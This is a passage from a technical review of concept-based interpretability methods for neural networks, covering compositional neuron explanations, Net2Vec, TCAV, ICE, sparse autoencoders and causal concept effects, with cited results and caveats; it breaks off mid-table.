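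In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by IoU, which makes it a fairer test of alignment. They used an image generator trained on photographs of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels over 10,000 generated images and left buildings unchanged. The labels therefore predicted what the units do, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so a unit's effect also depends on the surrounding part of the image.

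The generator is a favourable case, though, because its units fire before the image exists and help to produce it. When a unit's activity matches the trees in an image, it matches part of the network's output, whereas in a classifier it would match part of the input. Even for the generator, Bau and colleagues write that such correlations "are suggestive, but they do not prove" that the units cause the objects to appear.

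### Causal tests of descriptions in language models

Most of the newer evidence comes from language models, where researchers describe neurons or the directions found by sparse autoencoders and call both features. They usually collect texts that strongly activate a feature and have another language model summarise them, so the description is based on the feature's association with the input. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the usual scores for such descriptions poorly predict the effect of intervening on a neuron, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts.

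Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested the input and output sides of a feature's description separately. For the input side, a language model used the description to write sentences that should activate the feature and others that shouldn't. For the output side, they amplified the feature while the model under study continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description.

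Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on the words that a feature promotes did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For example, one feature fires mainly in sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two descriptions make sense together, since the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Of 100 sampled features whose descriptions had passed both tests, 41 had similar input and output descriptions, and 13 had descriptions with no clear relation.

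Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features with a high output score worked much better for controlling a model, even when their input score was low. One feature fires strongly on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it made the model repeat the word "school".

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for the gap. Ordinary texts change a model's activations only in certain directions, but an intervention can change them in others. Two models could then produce identical outputs on all the observed texts and still respond differently to the intervention, so no statistic computed from those texts alone can be used to predict the response.

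Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, answers "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature with the strongest association barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

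The overall figures cover four language models and include only cases where switching off a feature had an effect. A prediction based on the model's gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of these cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a prediction from a linear fit between the feature's activation and the answer. The linear fit scored below 50 per cent because it used only the last position in the prompt, where many of the features never fire. When a feature doesn't fire there, the fit predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign.

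The same experiments are relevant to TCAV, which also relies on gradients. The gradient predicted the effects of small changes almost exactly, but for most features it failed when the change was five times the largest activation observed. A TCAV score may therefore be a reasonable guide to the effect of slightly increasing stripes, but a poor one when the increase is drastic.

Association can still help find candidates. In one of the four models, features that Guo and colleagues selected by association had larger effects than those selected by gradient. *From Input to Output* (2026) also reports that, in one layer of one model, a filter based on descriptions of both inputs and outputs picked steerable features better than Arad and colleagues' output score. The filter beat the output score by 30.5 per cent and no filtering by 23.2 per cent, which implies that the output score did slightly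 worse than no filtering.

In other cases, a neuron clearly affects the output as its description would suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one neuron as responding to the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Changing its strength switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the examples. As with the ski resort, though, the researchers picked this neuron because an earlier calculation had assigned it a large influence.

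*ADAG* (2026) studies groups of neurons on the same kind of question. Switching off a single group usually had little effect, but switching off one labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas".

A small effect doesn't prove that a group of neurons is irrelevant, because other neurons may have the same function. A large effect shows only that the group matters for the inputs tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even if removing a feature destroys a behaviour, another feature might compensate on different data.

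Setting a whole neuron to zero can also be too crude a test of its description. If the neuron fires for both crossings and pianos, this disturbs how the network handles both. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes setting a neuron to zero only when its value falls within the range associated with one concept. The network should then get worse at that concept, while the way it handles others changes as little as possible.

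## Does the explanation cover part of a neuron's activity, a whole neuron or a whole layer?

Compositional explanations describe neurons one at a time, and usually only their strongest responses. Other methods cover more of a neuron's values, or many neurons together. La Rosa and Gilpin contrast "neuron clusters" with layers. If these clusters are parts of one neuron's activity, the phrase comes from a method they developed with Roberto Capobianco in 2023, which groups a neuron's activation values by range, such as all those between 2 and 3.

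### Five formulas for one neuron

The usual mask ignores all but the highest 0.5 per cent of a neuron's values, although later layers receive the lower ones too. Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method of La Rosa and colleagues, covers these values in four steps:

1. Collect all the neuron's non-zero values over the probing dataset.
2. Divide them into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the group whose average is closest to it.
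3. Take the lowest and highest value in each group as the ends of an activation range.
4. For each range, make a mask of the positions where the neuron's value lies inside it, and search for the formula with the best IoU.

This gives five formulas per neuron, each with up to three concepts. With a single range from the 0.5 per cent cut-off upwards, the method produces an ordinary compositional explanation. La Rosa and colleagues also tried 10 and 15 groups, but fewer than about 30 per cent of the resulting labels were new.

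Some neurons are consistent across their whole activation range. Neuron 455 in the last layer of ResNet-18 responds to streets in every part of its range, and the settings become more specific as activation rises. Neuron 368, by contrast, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different part of its range.

For this layer, the mean IoU was 0.05 with Network Dissection, 0.08 with compositional explanations and 0.15 with the clustered version. The last figure looks like a large improvement, but most of it comes from the weakest activations:

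| Activation range | Mean IoU | Unspecialised neurons | Predictions changed when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The top three ranges average only about 0.10. "Unspecialised" means the best formula is something like "black OR blue OR grey", which fits a large part of almost any photograph. La Rosa and colleagues got such formulas in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, so they regard them as default labels that the search returns when there is no pattern to find. A default label can still score well, because the formula and the range both cover so many positions that they are bound to overlap.

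Neurons seem to be unspecialised when their values are near zero, not whenever their values are low. ResNet-18 uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so its lowest range lies just above zero. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, values can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle range. The middle range was unspecialised in 95 per cent of the sampled neurons, and the lowest range in 5 per cent.

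The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range and counted how often the network's answer changed. They conclude that the network uses the full spectrum of activations. Masking even the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of the answers, so a default label doesn't mean that those values have no effect. But the ranges can contain very different numbers of values, and masking just the top 0.5 per cent changed 12.9 per cent of the answers, so the strongest activations may matter most per value.

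### What the lower ranges add

In the specialised ranges, La Rosa and colleagues often found general things such as buildings or sky at lower values and more complex objects at higher ones. The lower values also tended to lie around the object found at the higher values. This may partly be because the program enlarges coarse maps by interpolation, which surrounds every peak with intermediate values. The formula for a middle range may therefore describe whatever usually surrounds the object.

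The share of polysemantic neurons also depends on how much of their activity one examines. Mu and Andreas found 31 per cent when they looked only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 neurons across all five activation ranges and found about 85 per cent.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Mu and Andreas read one formula of ten concepts per neuron, while La Rosa and colleagues read five formulas of three concepts each and called a neuron polysemantic unless all five were related. La Rosa and colleagues must also have made some allowance for default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". If they had counted that label as unrelated to "street", little more than 7 per cent of the neurons could have had five related formulas, but they judged that about 15 per cent did. They warn that the inspection is subjective and the numbers only indicative.

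Still, the lower ranges can correct a false impression. Someone who saw only the top formula for neuron 368 would think it detects one thing. The drawbacks are that there are up to 15 concepts to read per neuron, many of them uninformative, and that the ends of the ranges depend on the clustering algorithm.

*NeuronScope* (2026) describes another way to divide up a neuron's activity in language models. It collects the texts that strongly activate the neuron and has language models propose broad explanations, break these into simple parts and group the parts by meaning. Each group of texts then gets its own description, which the system refines by checking it against the neuron's activations. Because this method divides by meaning rather than activation value, it can separate two unrelated concepts that activate a neuron equally strongly. K-means can't do that, but it covers the weaker activations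 that *NeuronScope* leaves out.

### One concept, many neurons

A compositional explanation matches one neuron to a combination of concepts, whereas *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) matches one concept to a combination of neurons. Fong and Vedaldi argue that a layer usually has far fewer neurons than a complex scene has concepts, so at least some concepts must be spread over several neurons.

Their method starts from the same kind of neuron masks as Network Dissection. For a concept such as "dog", Net2Vec learns a weight for every neuron in the layer and computes at each position

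score = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K)

where m is 1 if the neuron fires there and 0 if it doesn't, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The position counts as "dog" if the score is above ½, which means that the weighted sum is positive. Suppose the weights are 1 for a fur neuron, 2 for a snout neuron and −1.5 for a grass neuron. A position where fur and grass fire gets −0.5 and is left out, while a position where all three fire gets 1.5 and is included.

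The method reduces to a single neuron if all the weights but one are zero, so the two are easy to compare. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 76 per cent of the concepts, measured by IoU on pictures that Fong and Vedaldi had kept out of training. In the first layer, the figure was 92 per cent. The exceptions were mostly very small objects or concepts with few training pictures.

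Representing a concept doesn't require the whole layer, though. In the last convolutional layer, performance peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-neuron version as one of its baselines.

Neurons also take part in several concepts. About 15 per cent of the first-layer neurons were the best single match for at least 20 concepts. One neuron in the last convolutional layer fires on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so a neuron can respond to several concepts without being polysemantic.

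Net2Vec measures spatial alignment for a whole layer with the same masks and score as Network Dissection. But the IoU values of the two papers are not comparable, because Fong and Vedaldi compute theirs only over pictures that contain the concept. The score of a combination of neurons for "dog" therefore doesn't drop if the combination also fires on cats in pictures without dogs.

The weights also come from a classifier trained after the network itself, so the network may not use the neurons in that combination. Lee and colleagues relay the same objection to probing classifiers.

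Single neurons are still informative. From the third layer on, neurons with a higher IoU for a concept also tended to get a larger weight, and this correlation was significant for about 80 per cent of the concepts. A high IoU is therefore a reasonable sign that a neuron contributes to the concept, but not that it represents the concept alone.

### Why a layer might hold more concepts than neurons

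Researchers usually justify leaving single neurons behind with the superposition hypothesis, which makes Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument geometrical. A layer with *n* neurons produces *n* numbers, which one can picture as a point in an *n*-dimensional space. According to the hypothesis, the network gives each concept its own direction in this space and has many more directions than neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

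x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

Here x is the layer's activity, the f's are the directions, and the a's are the strengths of the concepts in the current input. The number of concepts *m* is much larger than *n*, no strength is negative, and nearly all are zero.

Two neurons are enough to see the consequences. Suppose they represent three concepts:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1 | 0 |
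| Piano | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires for crossings and pianos, and neuron 2 fires for pianos and dogs. A compositional explanation could correctly label neuron 1 "crossing OR piano", but it wouldn't show that the layer's activations distinguish pianos from crossings. Someone who looks at both neurons can see that activations of (0.6, 0.8) indicate a piano.

However, a crossing at strength 0.6 together with a dog at strength 0.8 gives the same two numbers, so the numbers alone don't determine which concepts are present. The layer can hold more concepts than neurons only if few of them occur together, because then the interpretation with the fewest concepts is nearly always right.

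This remains a hypothesis about real networks. Net2Vec's results fit it, but they would also fit a network that spreads each concept over several neurons without having more concepts than neurons. One would expect polysemantic neurons in both cases.

### Letting the method find the directions

Net2Vec and TCAV both work with a direction in a whole layer and need annotated pictures for each concept. Other methods first find recurring patterns, which people then name.

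ACE is an early example. As Lee and colleagues describe it, it takes pictures of one class, such as zebras, cuts them into segments of several sizes and clusters the segments. Someone looks at each cluster, decides what its segments have in common, and can then use the cluster in TCAV like any hand-picked set of examples.

ICE instead uses matrix factorisation, which approximates one large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Kůr and colleagues give the details. ICE also starts with pictures of one class. It stacks the activations from every position in every picture into a table Z and looks for two tables, U and H, without negative entries, that minimise

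‖Z − HᵀU‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the original table and the reconstruction. Each row of U is a direction in the layer, and H records how strongly each direction is present at each position.

For 100 pictures with 49 positions each and a layer of 512 neurons, Z has 4,900 rows and 512 columns, or about 2.5 million numbers. With ten directions, U and H together have about 54,000 numbers. A reduction this large can work only if the same patterns keep recurring.

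ACE assigns a segment to a cluster, while ICE can divide the activity at one position among several directions, such as "stripes" and "grass". For a new picture, ICE keeps U fixed and fits new strengths, which gives a map for each direction. It then multiplies the average of each map by a weight to get the direction's contribution to the score for "zebra". So ICE covers a whole layer and still shows where in the picture each direction is active.

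Kůr and colleagues prove that if such a method reconstructs a layer well, the reconstructed activations lead to nearly the same answer as the original ones, provided that the rest of the network doesn't greatly amplify small differences. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't establish that the directions correspond to units the network uses, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activity about equally well.

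### Sparse autoencoders

With ten directions for zebras, ICE summarises one class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the full set of directions that the superposition hypothesis predicts, and so it has many more directions than the layer has neurons. It consists of two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the layer's activity x into a longer list z, with one strength per feature. The function f, for example ReLU, sets many of these strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the active features, each with its own direction (a column of W_dec), to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the average of

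‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the strengths, and λ determines how heavily it counts.

In the piano example, both readings of (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the first term is zero for both. The strengths add up to 1 for "piano" and 1.4 for "crossing and dog", so the second term is smaller for "piano", and the SAE is trained towards that reading. Some newer designs replace the second term with a direct limit on the number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* strongest for each input.

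Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of dimensions in that layer. That is too many features to name by hand, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions.

Many SAE features look cleaner than neurons, which is the case for using SAEs. In early work on small language models, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and others have since scaled the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Feldhus and Kopf write that the field has generally shifted from neurons to SAE features because of polysemanticity. They also mention a 2025 result in which SAEs did worse than simple linear probes.

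### Does an SAE find the right features?

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on the data and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

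When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200), although they still explained about two thirds of the variance in the data. Since TopK's result shows that the task was possible, the other designs' failures show that good reconstruction is weak evidence of having found the right features.

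Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much more common than others, as they seem to be in practice. The share of directions that TopK recovered fell to 43 per cent. The other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. If language models resemble this artificial data, SAEs will tend to miss rare concepts. We don't know how closely they do, because the test assumes superposition and uses random directions.

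For real language models, they compared normal SAEs with versions that training could only partly change. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder's did. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they had started. If the usual tests measure how much an SAE has learned, these versions should do much worse. They mostly didn't:

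| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features pick out a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, so good scores there may reflect real learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that training can set freely, and the encoder has no such limit. Korznikov and colleagues claim only that the usual scores are not enough to show that SAE features are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless.

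### Would a second SAE find the same features?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much an SAE's features depend on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. For each comparison, they paired the two SAEs' features one to one and counted the close matches.

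For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of the features matched at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million and nearly the same at 50 million. The descriptions didn't consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they got worse. So an SAE can pass the standard tests even when most of its features have no close counterpart in the larger run.

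More data might not remove the disagreement completely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will eventually agree, but only if there is a single best set of features and training finds it. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and got substantially different features.

Other results they cite make this less alarming. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the features remain similar, even between different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that reappear across runs.

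If that is right, the instability matters more for some claims than others. "This layer distinguishes pianos from crossings" can be true even if each SAE represents the difference with different features. "The model has a feature for pianos" is a stronger claim, and would be better supported if the feature also appeared in a second run. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the network, but their labels can still change with the method or the probing dataset.

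### From the layer back to the neuron

La Rosa and Gilpin raise a different objection to SAEs. They write that an SAE might show that a layer has learned "table", "chair" and "room", but can't show which neuron recognises each concept or whether the concepts are spatially aligned within a neuron.

This is partly right. In a layer with one dimension per neuron, each SAE direction has one entry per neuron, which shows how much that neuron contributes to the reconstruction. In the toy example, "piano" is 0.6 of neuron 1 and 0.8 of neuron 2. Fong and Vedaldi use Net2Vec's weights similarly to calculate a neuron's share in a concept. But these shares don't show where in a picture neuron 1 fires, or everything else that makes it fire. Someone who plans to switch off neuron 1 needs to know this, and a compositional explanation is designed to show it.

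## What must the method be given before it can explain anything?

La Rosa and Gilpin list two requirements under assumptions: masks and access to the network's internals. These are independent, so a method that needs little of one can need a lot of the other.

### When only the outputs are available

Someone who uses a network through an online service can send it pictures and read its answers, but can't look at its neurons. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that works in this situation. It is the average change in the output when someone adds a concept to a picture and leaves everything else alone:

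CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for picture I, and E is an average over pictures. The "do" means that someone adds the concept to the picture or removes it, instead of choosing pictures that already have or lack it.

Goyal and colleagues show why this matters with networks that distinguish horizontal from vertical bars. In one dataset, 60 per cent of the horizontal bars and 40 per cent of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. If the two kinds of bar are equally common, 60 per cent of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40 per cent of green ones. A perfect classifier would therefore answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, even if it ignored colour. The measured difference was 0.21. When the researchers recoloured the bars, the output stayed the same, so the CaCE was 0, but TCAV gave colour a score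 of 0.76.

When 99 per cent of the horizontal bars and 1 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the network relied on colour, with a CaCE of 0.58 and a TCAV score of 1.00. But the TCAV score was also 1.00 when the shares were 90 and 10 per cent, even though the network did not rely on colour then. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and direction distorted the TCAV score. Another possible reason is that TCAV does not measure the size of an effect.

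*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that CaCE requires either a setting where people can change the concept directly or a generative model that imitates the change. Recolouring a bar is easy, but it is hard to remove a car from a street photograph and fill in what was behind it. For the generative model, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate pictures, on pictures with concept labels. It can produce two pictures from the same random settings, one with the concept and one without.

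Goyal and colleagues tested this on photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object, so they knew the true effect. When the object was in 99 per cent of the bathrooms and 1 per cent of the showers, the true CaCE was 0.69 and the estimate from generated pairs was 0.65. A variant that starts from an existing photograph gave an estimate of only 0.35. The generator can also learn the correlations that CaCE is meant to avoid, for example by adding cars whenever someone asks for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues can't rule this out for natural photographs.

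*CEBaB* (2022) applies the same definition to language models and adds a version for individual texts, which compares the output before and after the concept changes.

### Activations, gradients and retraining

Compositional explanations and CLIP-Dissect need the activations of the neurons they describe, and TCAV also needs gradients. A concept bottleneck model needs the most, because someone has to train or retrain the network.

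In practice, anyone who has a network's weights can usually compute both activations and gradients. Access therefore seldom decides between compositional explanations and TCAV. The data about concepts is more likely to, because the two methods need very different kinds:

| Method | Access to the network | Data about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CaCE | Outputs | Image labels and a generator, or a way to edit the concept directly |
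| CLIP-Dissect | Activations | A word list and an image-text model |
| Compositional explanations | Activations | A mask for every concept in every picture |
| Open-vocabulary compositional explanations | Activations | A word list and a segmentation model |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Example pictures of each concept |
| Concept bottleneck model | Training | Usually concept labels for the training pictures |

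Human-defined concepts generally require annotations, as Poeta and colleagues note, but ICE and sparse autoencoders can run without any.

### Why masks were the bottleneck

Masks take the most work to produce of all the inputs in the table. Thirty example pictures may be enough to use TCAV for "crossing", but a compositional explanation needs someone to outline every crossing in the probing dataset and do the same for every other concept that might appear in the formula. Outlining is slow, and annotators don't always do it consistently.

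Few datasets have masks that mark where each concept appears in an image, so researchers could look only for the concepts in those datasets. This is why Mu and Andreas's neuron for vertical rails was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The problem is worse for specialised networks. Someone studying a bird classifier would want masks for curved bills and blue wings, but the usual datasets label furniture and buildings.

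Bau and colleagues had already used a segmentation model, which divides a picture into labelled regions, to draw masks in 2020. But that model could recognise only the concepts it had been trained on. Newer open-vocabulary segmentation models accept any list of words, because they build on models trained on both images and text. La Rosa and Gilpin's method uses one of these:

1. The user lists the concepts, in one list or several. A bird researcher might have separate lists for species, colours and body parts.
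2. For each list, the segmentation model gives every pixel the concept that fits it best. The pixels that receive "wing" become the mask for "wing".
3. The program uses these masks to compute Clustered Compositional Explanations in the usual way, with five formulas per neuron.

The user can then look at the results, change a list and run the method again. One neuron in a scene classifier first got the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The pictures suggested shops and shop windows, which weren't on the list. After La Rosa and Gilpin added them, they appeared in the formula and the IoU rose.

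Each pixel gets only one concept from each list, so "red AND car" can match a pixel only if "red" and "car" are in different lists.

### Do the model's masks work as well as human ones?

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two kinds of masks on 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained to classify scenes. The probing dataset was ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with human masks. The open-vocabulary method used the same list of concepts but drew its own masks. A third version used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary. The mean IoU was similar for all three:

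| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed vocabulary | Open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The paper's main table repeats the range 2 open-vocabulary figures for range 3, as does an earlier draft by La Rosa and Gilpin, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. The 0.105 above is from the appendix, where the other four open-vocabulary rows match the main table.

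These scores show that the search finds formulas that fit about equally well, but not that the model's masks are correct, because the program scores each version against its own masks. If the segmentation model labels every storage tank as an arcade machine, a neuron that fires on storage tanks can get a high IoU for "arcade machine". The test also provides little evidence about complex formulas, because it used a single list, so OR was the only useful way to combine concepts.

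The second test was closer to the method's intended use. La Rosa and Gilpin used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species and wrote lists of species, colours, shapes and body parts. They had no human masks for these concepts, so for comparison they ran the bird network on ADE20K. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.077 with the open vocabulary, 0.052 with ADE20K's human masks and 0.029 with the fixed vocabulary.

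Some neurons in the bird network got labels such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328) from ADE20K. La Rosa and Gilpin call these labels hallucinations. That may be too harsh, because the neurons do fire on pool tables, but such a label explains little about how the network recognises birds.

### What people thought of the labels

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw pictures that highlighted the regions where the neuron was active. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they rated how many of a label's concepts appeared in those regions (alignment), how many had the right level of detail (precision) and how many were useful for the network's task (relevance).

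| Network and masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human (on ADE20K) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The scene results are better evidence than the IoU scores because the raters judged the pictures, not the masks. Their ratings did not differ significantly between human and open-vocabulary labels. However, each method's labels came from a different set of neurons, so the comparison is indirect.

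For birds, the large gap in relevance is partly due to the word lists, since a list that includes bird species will produce more relevant labels than one that includes unrelated objects such as pool tables. The fixed vocabulary did best on alignment because its labels nearly always included "bird", which is hard to call wrong when all the pictures show birds. La Rosa and Gilpin consider this a flaw in the ratings and think quantitative scores should remain the main test.

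### Trusting the segmentation model

The open-vocabulary method relies on another neural network instead of human masks. To see how much this changes the explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin compared formulas based on human masks with open-vocabulary formulas on ADE20K. From the lowest activation range to the highest, the formulas shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of their concepts. They therefore differ most for a neuron's strongest activations, which researchers usually care about most.

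Many of the disagreements are about wording or detail. One neuron is "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's, and probably detects media players in general. To find such cases, La Rosa and Gilpin looked for a shared broader term in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and checked how often the competing concepts occur in the same pictures. They sorted the mismatches as follows:

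- For 4 per cent of the concepts, a broader term covers both labels.
- For 8 per cent, the two concepts occur together in more than three quarters of the pictures, as with "traffic light" and "road".
- For 17 per cent, they occur together in more than half.
- For 19 per cent, they rarely or never occur together.

The last group is the most worrying, because the choice of masks can change what the neuron appears to detect. The human label isn't necessarily the right one, though. La Rosa and Gilpin think both versions do poorly in these cases because the list has no word for what the neuron detects, such as a visual pattern.

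Adding the missing word may not help if it describes a pattern. The segmentation models learned from phrases such as "a photo of a...", which suit objects better than stripes. The method might label the neuron that fires on zebra crossings "crosswalk" rather than "horizontal lines" simply because its masks for crossings are better.

The lists must also be chosen carefully. The model has to assign a concept to every pixel, so it may choose a wrong one if the list has no suitable word. Generic entries such as "background" can reduce this problem, but not with every model. If "cat" and "animal" are in the same list, they compete for the same pixels. Adding one word can also change the masks of all the other words in the list.

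La Rosa and Gilpin tried five segmentation models and found broadly similar results, but for the bird network's highest range, the mean IoU varied from 0.042 to 0.077. The best score came from the model they had used to develop the word lists, so the other models might improve with lists developed for them.

### The same network, explained with other pictures

Even with perfect masks, the explanation can depend on which pictures are chosen. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two labelled datasets from Broden, ADE20K and Pascal. They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons, and 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

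Neuron 239 might respond to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that a label from one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 in the other. But a low IoU doesn't rule out a polysemantic neuron, because IoU depends on how common a concept is. If a neuron's mask covers 0.5 per cent of a dataset and horses cover 0.01 per cent, the IoU for "horse" can't exceed 0.02, even if the neuron fires on every horse.

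TCAV's concept vectors also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the vectors from the two datasets was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets contain different mixes of pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20K. Poor training doesn't explain the difference, since the classifiers behind the vectors generally detected their concepts well.

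La Rosa and Gilpin's results also varied with the dataset. They explained the same 50 neurons of the scene classifier with several datasets that have human masks. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.050 with Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and 0.098 with an extended version of ADE20K.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with pictures similar to those it was trained on. This used to be difficult because few datasets had concept labels. The open-vocabulary method makes it much easier because the pictures no longer need masks made by people. But different pictures can still lead to different explanations.

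### Concepts that are hard to learn or too many to read

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. In one case, the explanation for "bathroom" consisted of "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". All five were harder for a simple classifier to detect than "bathroom" itself. They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising things that are harder to recognise.

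This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't settle whether the network uses those concepts. The researchers measured difficulty with features from a different network, trained on other pictures. A network might also use a rough bathtub detector that works well in bathrooms and badly elsewhere.

The final experiment tested how many concepts people can handle, with 125 participants. Participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57 per cent when it used 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Even with 8 concepts, participants predicted the network's answer correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw example pictures instead.

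The limit applies to the concepts a person has to read, not to those the program searches. A formula with three concepts is well within it, as are the 15 concepts that five activation ranges can produce for one neuron. But all 512 neurons in the ResNet-18 layer can together produce up to 7,680 concepts, so the user has to choose which neurons to read about.

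## Is the explanation a logical formula, a number or a sentence?

Two methods applied to the same neuron and the same pictures may still produce different kinds of explanation. La Rosa and Gilpin describe the contrast as "logical vs. statistical explanations". This leaves out explanations written as sentences, and some methods use statistics to find logical formulas.

### One neuron in four forms

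Suppose a neuron responds to black and white stripes, and researchers test it on 100 photographs. Ten show a zebra crossing, and the neuron outputs 3 for each. Ten show piano keys and ten show a striped shirt, and it outputs 1 for each of these. It outputs 0 for the other 70. The researchers' concept list includes "crossing" and "piano" but has no word for striped shirts.

| Form | Description of the neuron | What would count against it | What it leaves out |
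|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | crossing OR piano | Crossings or pianos that don't activate the neuron, or other things that do | Crossings activate it three times as strongly |
| Weighted sum | 3 × crossing + 1 × piano | New photographs with values far from the prediction | Striped shirts |
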